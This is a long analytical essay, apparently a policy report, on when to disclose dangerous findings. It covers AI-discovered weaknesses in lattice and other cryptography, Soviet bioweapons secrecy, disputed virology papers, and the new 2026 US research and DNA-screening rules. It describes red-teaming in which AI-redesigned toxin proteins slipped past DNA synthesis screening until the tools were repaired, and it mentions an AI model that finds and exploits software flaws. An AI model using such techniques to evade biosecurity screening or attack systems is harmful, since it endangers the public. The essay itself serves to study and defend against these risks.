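Suppose a hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2030, a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2035, and the hospital's records must stay private for ten years. The hospital finishes five years before the computer arrives, but an attacker who recorded its encrypted data between 2025 and 2030 can still read that data while it is sensitive.

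Digital signatures are less urgent, because an attacker has to forge one while somebody is still checking it. Old recordings don't help with that.

### What three decades of notice achieved

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. It published the first finished standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. People call these methods post-quantum cryptography, although they run on ordinary computers.

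In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting deadlines for replacing current encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the government's most important systems must use the new methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish the switch.

| Step | Year | Years after Shor's paper |
|---|---|---|
| NIST asks for replacements | 2016 | 22 |
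| First standards | 2024 | 30 |
| Key agreement, most important federal systems | 2030 | 36 |
| Signatures, most important federal systems | 2031 | 37 |
| All federal systems | 2035 | 41 |

Web browsing has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, announced in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and hosting companies had switched it on, and most users got it through automatic updates. But the figure covers only connections between users and Cloudflare, not banks' internal networks, factory equipment or most other places where encryption is built into systems that are rarely updated. Websites had also barely started to replace the signatures that prove their identity.

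The US government has been slow even with its own purchases. New equipment for national security systems does not have to resist quantum computers until 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Until recently, even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of engineers, planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now.

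So thirty years of notice produced good standards and a partial migration. For most of that time there was no standard replacement to install, but the delay had some benefit. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told CyberScoop that every round of evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of a newly found flaw, as Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had adopted it early would have been more vulnerable to attackers with ordinary computers.

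Delays in replacing encryption have been harder to defend since 2024. Replacing it costs money now, and the benefit is that encrypted data recorded years earlier stays unreadable in the 2030s.

### The lattice papers

In 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in the replacements. In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate signature method that NIST was still evaluating. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cut the estimated effort to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical. HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which Anthropic thought would remove much of its appeal. The company reported the attack on NIST's public forum the same day. Hardly anyone was relying on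 HAWK, so immediate publication exposed almost nobody and may have kept NIST from making a bad choice.

The next results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that people had already started to use. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with the secret key and very hard without it. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern shortens the keys but might also help an attacker.

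On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on some structured-lattice problems. Anthropic had already shown the results to the US government and, on 16 November, to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The CIRG published an assessment on the same day as the papers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is important in theory and useless in practice. As the lattice's structured parts grow, the cost of the attack rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But it starts from an enormous cost. With invented formulas, the comparison looks like this:

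| Size *n* | Older attack, 2^(*n*/2) steps | New attack, 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |

The new attack has an advantage only at the largest size. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get extra security by adding structured parts. For their smallest versions, CIRG estimated that the real attack would require far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations.

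The panel advised people to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It expected the attack to improve soon but couldn't say whether the improvements would reach the sizes in use. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic's papers also contained good news, such as results that strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers no pattern to exploit.

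Two weeks' private notice gave independent experts time to explain the result before others tried to. They needed that time because rumours of an AI breakthrough in codebreaking had been circulating for days. Two weeks would have been far too short to replace any encryption, but none needed replacing. Even so, Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are years away and that RSA was unaffected.

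### The warning of 2 December

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The statement, on the NSA's website, names no company or algorithm. The agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry to upgrade quickly. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call within hours.

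At first, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the agencies meant weaknesses unrelated to those papers. Researchers at the two companies had found these separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not affect the new standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

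| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 November | 2 December, existence only |
| Who heard first | US government, some outside cryptographers | US government, later some companies |
| Affected methods | Named | Not named |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Yes | No |
| Official advice | Keep adopting the new standards | Adopt the new standards faster |

The three-day gap was a mistake. On Monday, a network manager heard that AI had weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM. On Wednesday, the government said that AI had found unspecified problems with encryption and that everyone should switch to ML-KEM quickly. The manager could reasonably have waited to switch. One sentence distinguishing the two findings would have removed this reason for delay, and it probably wouldn't have helped an attacker much.

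Official advice also differed in tone. NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems, and is preparing a faster timetable than the one it published on 27 October. In Otto's report, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

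### What defenders can do with it

A warning without details is useful here because a general remedy already exists. According to the joint statement, the new standards rely on different mathematics, so moving to them removes the weakness, whatever it is. Windows users who had stopped trusting MD5 had the same kind of protection against Flame's secret attack. German cipher experts in 1939, by contrast, knew that Enigma had failed but not what to change.

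The NSA's advice follows this logic. The agency tells operators of national security systems to list where they use public-key cryptography, identify equipment they can't update, and buy systems whose algorithms they can replace. Most of these steps would be worth taking even if the discoveries turned out to be minor.

Without details, though, defenders can't decide what to fix first. Suppose a company has 100 systems, ten of which use an affected method, and can replace the encryption in 20 systems a year. It can fix the ten in six months if it knows which they are, but if it has to choose at random, it will take about 4.6 years on average to reach the last one. In practice the company would start with the systems that hold its most valuable data, which helps, but those may not be the vulnerable ones.

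Defenders also can't check whether a cheap temporary measure would be enough, or whether recordings of their past traffic are already readable. They have to take the agencies' word that the threat isn't immediate, which is hard for people who remember that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026, updated as the story developed) that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The question is reasonable, because the designers of DES knew of an attack for about 16 years before outsiders published it.

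Soghoian worries most about a rushed migration, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Replacing encryption in a hurry can take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Both can be right, because a frightened executive may order a hasty upgrade even when the official message is calm.

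The silence made this worse. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The experts who could have corrected it were mostly quiet. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

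Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which is one sign that the discoveries are serious. But this is weak evidence that a vague warning works, because the two companies know what they found. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who told people not to ignore the warning, had also had a private briefing, according to *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026). The response of hospitals, utilities and small firms that got only the public statement would be better evidence, but it is too early to know what they will do.

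### What attackers learn

Attackers also learned from the announcements that some encryption in use has a mathematical weakness, that AI models can find it, and that it isn't in the post-quantum standards. This information is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and probably a more serious one than Project Zero's notices about unnamed software flaws. Everyone expects browsers to have more bugs, but far fewer people expected an AI model to find new weaknesses in encryption that experts had studied for decades, and mathematicians search harder for a result they know exists.

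Defenders' actions may give away more, especially when they respond precisely to a secret. Google has announced that its Chrome browser will stop accepting one common type of key from the organisations that vouch for websites from 15 March 2027. Johnson notes that Google gave no explanation. Such a change can have ordinary reasons, so outsiders should not treat it as confirmation of anything, but an attacker can still use it as a hint about where to look.

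How much this helps an attacker depends on whether they were already looking. A large intelligence agency with good mathematicians presumably was. Most criminals can't repeat the work without a comparable model, and both companies say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The people who gain most are probably those who will soon have a good enough model but might not have thought of using it on this problem.

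Silence wouldn't have kept them away for long. The joint statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found exactly the same weaknesses, though Johnson reads it that way. If they did, two of a handful of leading laboratories made the same discovery within a few months of each other. That would suggest a far higher rediscovery rate than the 5.7 per cent a year in RAND's stockpile of software exploits, and a third laboratory, perhaps one that doesn't report to the US government, might soon make the discovery too. An early warning would then do less harm, because most of what it gives away would come out anyway.

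Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already stopped the laboratories' cryptography research and proposed a "first look" at findings from any future work. This could prevent leaks, but it would also leave fewer people on the defenders' side looking for weaknesses and let an agency that benefits from secrecy decide whether to tell the public. The two companies argue that other countries have laboratories too.

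### The risk of choosing the wrong replacement

A vague warning pushes everyone towards the same few standards at the same time. If an attacker later breaks ML-KEM, those who migrated to it will have moved their secrets from a system with a known problem to one with a flaw they didn't know about.

One protection is a hybrid, which combines an old and a new encryption method so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose the chance that someone breaks the old method by 2040 is 50 per cent and the chance for the new one is 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 2.5 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the same improvement in AI could produce both attacks. But it can't be higher than 5 per cent, so on this measure the hybrid is never worse than the new method alone.

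CIRG recommends hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics, systems that can change algorithms quickly, and more standards of different designs, even if some are less efficient. NIST has chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM, but was still writing the standard in 2026. The panel also asked AI laboratories to report which systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how hard they had tried. Those reports would help people choose a replacement, and would tell attackers little beyond which efforts are likely to fail.

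### Proving a result without publishing it

Outsiders can sometimes verify an attack without seeing it. In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers announced a more efficient way to run Shor's algorithm against the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, which is about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of quantum operations, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without showing them why.

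A simple version involves a colour-blind friend and two balls that look identical to him. You tell him they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would guess right half the time, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned which ball is which colour.

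Google's proof concerned a program that runs the hidden circuit on a large set of test inputs and counts its operations. The proof shows that a circuit matching a published digital fingerprint gave the right answers within the stated number of operations, and anyone can verify this without seeing the circuit. The figure of 500,000 qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof doesn't cover, and an error in the checking program could make a false claim look true.

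This is considerably better than asking people to take the result on trust. A cryptocurrency developer can check the central claim and plan accordingly, while an attacker would still have to design the circuit and build the computer.

A zero-knowledge proof would have been harder to use on 2 December, because it hides the method but not the claim being proved. A convincing proof of an attack would have revealed which encryption the attack works against. Google could safely name its target because nobody has a machine that can run the circuit, and Shor had already named the same target in 1994. For a weakness the agencies won't identify, the closest substitute is to have a trusted outside panel examine the work and vouch for how serious it is, as CIRG did for the lattice papers. No independent group has publicly done this for the undisclosed discoveries.

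## Biology: the Soviet weapons programme and the disputes over publication

People can act on a vague warning about encryption because they have a replacement ready to install. A new disease may have no vaccine or drug, and developing one usually takes years, so a warning has to come much earlier to be useful. This section compares one very large secret, the Soviet weapons programme, with several discoveries that scientists published in full.

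### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 people. The network included five main military research institutes, three pilot plants and five factories that could make either civilian or military products. Some of its scientists worked on bacteria that resisted a range of antibiotics, which would have made the usual treatment ineffective.

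The Convention had no inspectors, and a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory from the outside. American openness didn't help either. The United States had publicly ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials seem to have thought this was a trick, which is consistent with Green and Long's argument.

The secrecy also hid accidents. In July 1971 a field test on an island in the Aral Sea caused a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three. The outbreak didn't become widely known until 2002.

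### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 68 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and leaflets warned residents not to buy meat from unofficial markets, which could not help people who had already breathed in the spores.

Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the CIA on the case, thought the meat story was plausible. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to audiences in the United States and persuaded quite a few of them.

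The accident killed dozens of people in a large city, but it took 13 years to get an admission that the military was responsible. It came in 1992 from Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

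### What the defectors revealed

Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme since at least 1980 but badly underestimated its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's second-in-command, later known as Ken Alibek, confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992. Some of Alibek's more alarming claims remain unconfirmed, and foreign inspectors never got into the Soviet military's own laboratories.

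Britain and the United States at first kept Pasechnik's account secret and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and in 1992 Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop. The private pressure may have helped, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing and could no longer pay for the programme.

Medical defences came later. In 1999 the US government started a national stockpile of medicines and dropped a plan to destroy its remaining samples of smallpox virus. In 2000 it ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, it decided to buy enough for every American. Alibek's warnings helped persuade officials that smallpox might return, but two events in 1995 had also worried them. A Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway,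 and Iraq admitted that it had made germ weapons.

Western governments took 15 years from 1974 to learn how large the programme was, and the United States took another 11 to order the vaccine. The case is strong evidence that secrecy leaves defenders less prepared. It provides much less evidence about harm, because nobody is known to have attacked another country with these weapons. The 71 people known to have died in the two accidents were all Soviet citizens, whose doctors and neighbours would have benefited from knowing the truth.

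### Mousepox, 2001

The open cases also began with an accident. Australian researchers were trying to control mice with a virus that would make them infertile. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people. In 2001 they reported that the altered virus killed naturally resistant mice and about half of the vaccinated mice.

People feared that someone would make the same change to smallpox and defeat the vaccine. The researchers said they wanted to warn people that this was possible so that others could start working on protection. An American team later made a deadlier version of the researchers' virus and tested an existing antiviral drug against it. This was defensive research, but it also created another virus of the kind people were worried about, and no vaccine or drug now in use seems to have come from it.

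The paper had more effect on research rules. A committee of the US National Academies used it as a leading example in recommending that risky experiments be reviewed. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise it on such work.

### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the virus then disappeared. In October 2005 American scientists published the last parts of its genetic sequence and reported that they had rebuilt the virus. They wanted to learn why it had been so deadly and whether modern drugs and vaccines would work against it. Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory, or that someone else would use the published sequence to make it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the work shortly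 before publication and approved it.

The research on the 1918 virus did bring some of the promised benefit. Researchers found that existing antiviral drugs protected mice against the virus, and after the 2009 influenza pandemic they found that the vaccine for that strain did too. People who were infected or vaccinated in 2009 would therefore probably have some protection if the 1918 virus returned. This is useful to know, but governments had developed the vaccine against the 2009 virus, which was already spreading, so the 1918 research revealed an existing defence rather than creating a new one.

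### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The researchers argued that the results would help health agencies watch for the same mutations in wild viruses and choose which vaccines to prepare. The danger was that someone would copy the work, or that the virus would escape and start a pandemic.

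In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of doing the same for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The board reversed its position partly because of new information. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die, and the board had heard more about how the mutations could help surveillance. The board's first plan was also impractical. It assumed that scientists and health officials with a good reason could still get the missing details, but no organisation was ready to decide who qualified or to keep the details from leaking. A World Health Organization meeting in February had concluded that nobody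 could set up such a system quickly. So the board was partly choosing between full publication and no useful access.

The surveillance benefit is the easiest to trace. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), drawing partly on this research, listed genetic changes for laboratories to look for in H5N1. Laboratories still check new samples for such changes. The list's value is uncertain, because a mutation can have different effects in different strains, and the list helps only if someone takes samples. H5N1 circulated among American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it there in 2024. As for vaccines, the United States had already licensed one against H5N1 in 2007.

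Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but this offers limited reassurance because few people had the skill and equipment to repeat the work, and most of those who did already worked in influenza laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" was therefore probably small in 2012, though it may be larger now.

### Horsepox, 2018

In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published a paper on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Experts had considered this infeasible for viruses of its kind (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Horsepox is not regulated, but smallpox belongs to the same family. Only two laboratories officially keep smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone make it without access to either.

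The company Tonix paid for the work because it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that another company already had one. US regulators approved that vaccine in 2019, and health services used it against mpox, a related disease, in 2022. Evans also argued that governments wouldn't take the risk seriously until somebody demonstrated it.

Some evidence supports this second argument. The White House science office began a review of the rules for selling synthetic DNA in 2018, and Epstein and colleagues link renewed government interest to the horsepox paper. But officials held a few meetings and then let the review lapse until August 2020, so if the paper was a warning, the government took more than two years to act on it.

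### Which defences came from publication?

None of the four papers has led to a vaccine that governments use. The clearest defensive result of publishing this kind of research is the screening of DNA orders, which owes more to an earlier paper. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. Epstein and colleagues note that specialists weren't surprised, because others had done most of the groundwork by 1981. But Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, called it a warning about terrorism, and the paper changed the political debate.

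Companies that make DNA began to compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and to check who was buying. They were worried by the anthrax letters and wanted to prevent badly written laws. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* ordered a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA to a London house, which embarrassed the industry into doing more. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. It first tied screening rules to research funding under a 2023 executive order, but President Trump withdrew them in 2025 before they had fully taken effect. A new version followed in November 2026.

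That version takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus paper. An open warning eventually produced a defence, but *r*, the time needed to put protection in place, was about as long as Western governments took to learn of Biopreparat and order a smallpox vaccine.

Vaccines have followed publication much faster when the disease was already spreading. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. No attacker gained much from the sequence, because the virus was already infecting people. This case strongly supports sharing data about natural outbreaks quickly, but it offers little support for publishing how to make a virus that nobody has caught.

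### A botulinum toxin that wasn't so new

Since 2012, researchers have twice tried publishing a finding without its most dangerous details. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in about 40 years, which they called type H. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and they reported that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise type H well. They published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until somebody had developed a treatment.

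In 2015 a team at the CDC found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. The team also found that the standard antitoxin for type A, which hospitals already had, neutralised it.

The Californian team made a reasonable decision given what it knew. If its claim had been right, publishing the sequence would have helped attackers while doctors had no treatment to give patients. But other laboratories reportedly had trouble getting the bacteria to test, so the claim went uncorrected for well over a year. Withholding a sequence doesn't have to cause this delay, because a second laboratory with the right permits could have repeated the antitoxin test within weeks and published the result without the sequence.

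### Toxins that DNA screening missed

The second case started with DNA screening, which mostly works by checking whether an order resembles anything on a list of known dangers. The software does well on ordinary cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool in a blind test caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences it should have flagged.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could get around DNA screening. Freely available AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different while its shape, and possibly its effect, stays the same. Horvitz and Wittmann tried this on a computer with ricin, a plant poison. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the redesigned versions passed the screening. Ticong (2025) reports that up to 100% of AI-designed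 toxins escaped DNA screens.

Horvitz took the result to a workshop in October 2023. A White House biosecurity official there told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech. The researchers then adopted coordinated disclosure from software security. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and officials to test and repair the screening tools.

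The full study, *The Paraphrase Project*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. It covered about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the tools missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences before the repair. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that at least one tool failed in every case, and that detection was 97 per cent after the repair.

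| Test | Sequences flagged |
|---|---|
| Known dangerous sequences, not redesigned | More than 95% |
| Redesigned ricin, 2023, before the repair | Virtually none |
| Redesigned versions of 72 proteins, before the repair | Hundreds missed |
| Redesigned versions of 72 proteins, after the repair | About 97% |

The second and fourth rows aren't a direct before-and-after comparison, because the first test covered only ricin. The improvement across all 72 proteins was clearly large, but calling it a jump from almost nothing to 97 per cent would overstate it.

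Defenders knew about the weakness in October 2023 and had a repair about ten months later. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, first made the weakness public in December 2024, too late for its readers to use it against a company with the new software. Someone who found it independently could have used it during those ten months, and the design tools were free. But Science News quotes James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience as saying that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Secrecy during a repair is much safer when hardly anyone is looking for the flaw than when many people are, as with web browsers.

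### Who gets to see the data

Microsoft and its partners withheld some material even after the repair. Scientists who want the redesigned sequences or the software have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and give their name, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request and can release less dangerous material more readily than the rest. Users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to maintain this system and arranged to release data once they are no longer dangerous. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system.

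The NSABB lacked roughly this kind of system in 2012. The system makes the general finding public and lets other scientists check the results, which was difficult with the botulinum toxin. It hasn't had a hard test yet, and a committee of this kind can still make a bad decision or have its data stolen.

The same group kept looking for weaknesses. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repaired tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their genes. Two of the four tools did this well without changes, and new versions of the other two improved. The paper identifies the companies only by number, and IBBIS controls access to the data.

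Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory tests with harmless proteins, which suggest that it is hard to use current AI tools to design a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. They expect this to change. If AI can design a working toxin unlike any found in nature, software that searches for resemblances will miss it. Developers would then need software that predicts what a protein does, and none is ready for use.

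Some people in the field deliberately hide which companies have weak screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want public reports to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. This is sensible while many suppliers don't screen properly, but it also protects careless companies from embarrassment. Arora and colleagues found that software makers patched faster when a flaw became public, and a DNA company doesn't face that pressure if its weakness stays hidden. An official who tests suppliers in private and can cut them off from their customers would avoid this problem.

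### Why a vaccine isn't a patch

The Microsoft study worked like a software disclosure because the weakness was in software. Developers could rewrite the screening tools and send them to DNA companies over the internet, which they can't do with a vaccine.

A new vaccine has traditionally taken about ten years. Someone has to design it, test it in animals and then in thousands of people, build factories, and persuade people to take it. The Covid-19 vaccines were by far the fastest ever developed, and Britain authorised the first one 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. By then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people by official counts, and most of the world waited many more months for a dose.

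If somebody gave vaccine developers the same 90 days' notice of a new virus that Project Zero gives software makers, the exposure window would look like this:

| Defence | *r* | Exposure after 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch in the first section's example | 60 days | None |
| Vaccine at Covid-19 speed, counting only the time to first authorisation | 326 days | 236 days |
| Vaccine at the traditional speed | About 10 years | More than 9½ years |

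A disclosure deadline makes little sense with numbers like these, because a vaccine trial can't go much faster than people's immune systems respond. Infections also spread from person to person. Worms can spread between computers that have missed an update, but engineers can disconnect those machines and restore them from backups.

Defenders can shorten *r* by preparing before they know which disease is coming. Good ventilation and protective masks work against many airborne germs, and factories that can switch quickly between vaccines save months. Like dropping MD5, these measures don't require a detailed description of the threat, which weakens the case for publishing one. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the DNA screening rules, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, would like more money for vaccines and hospital preparations.

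### Current US policy

The United States now tries to stop the most dangerous experiments instead of deciding what to do with the results. A policy dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. The policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, which mostly required extra review.

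The seven outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review any project that might produce one of them. A scientist who gets such a result unexpectedly has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Applied to the four disputed studies, the ban would probably have worked like this:

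| Study | Closest banned outcome | US federal money? | Would the ban have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Weakening a vaccine's protection | No | No, and the result was an accident |
| 1918 influenza | Recreating an extinct virus | Yes | Yes |
| H5N1 | Making a virus spread more easily | Yes, both teams | Yes |
| Horsepox | Possibly recreating an extinct virus | No, a private company paid | No |

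The policy urges institutions without federal money to follow similar rules but can't make them. Further legislation would have to cover privately funded research.

The policy contains little about publication. Applicants have to consider risks from information, and their safety plans can include telling a journal before they submit a paper. If a journal asks, the researchers must describe the precautions they took. Editors "could consider" a stricter review. The policy doesn't set up an organisation like IBBIS to hold sensitive details, so a team with an alarming result would still have to make its own arrangements.

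Scientists disagree about whether the ban goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted tighter control of this work, but thinks the wording is so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the tuberculosis projects are typical of what the rules stop, the rules are blocking useful research for little gain in safety.

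The details are still unsettled. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

The White House issued a separate policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. In June, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) had described most screening as voluntary and uneven. The new policy will require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and use screening software that NIST has tested. NIST will also run mock attacks on the suppliers, which would give careless companies a reason to improve without identifying them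 to criminals.

The rules don't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would move in that direction. According to 王, Gronvall also points out that the rules apply only to new DNA-making machines, so laboratories can keep using the ones they have.

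Neither policy stops anyone from designing a dangerous protein on a computer. The July policy explicitly permits purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a restricted list. The policy does apply when someone wants to make the result in a laboratory. The Microsoft study would therefore still be legal, as would the same work by someone who didn't intend to tell the DNA companies.

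## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking capability announced but restricted

Microsoft told DNA companies about one weakness in their software and kept it from the public until the companies had fixed it. In April 2026 Anthropic took a similar approach on a much larger scale. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but gave only selected defenders access to it.

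Less than five months later, anyone could download a rival model that was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. This makes 2026 the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, because some firms had the capability early, others only knew it existed, and the date when attackers could get something similar is known.

### What Anthropic announced and what it kept back

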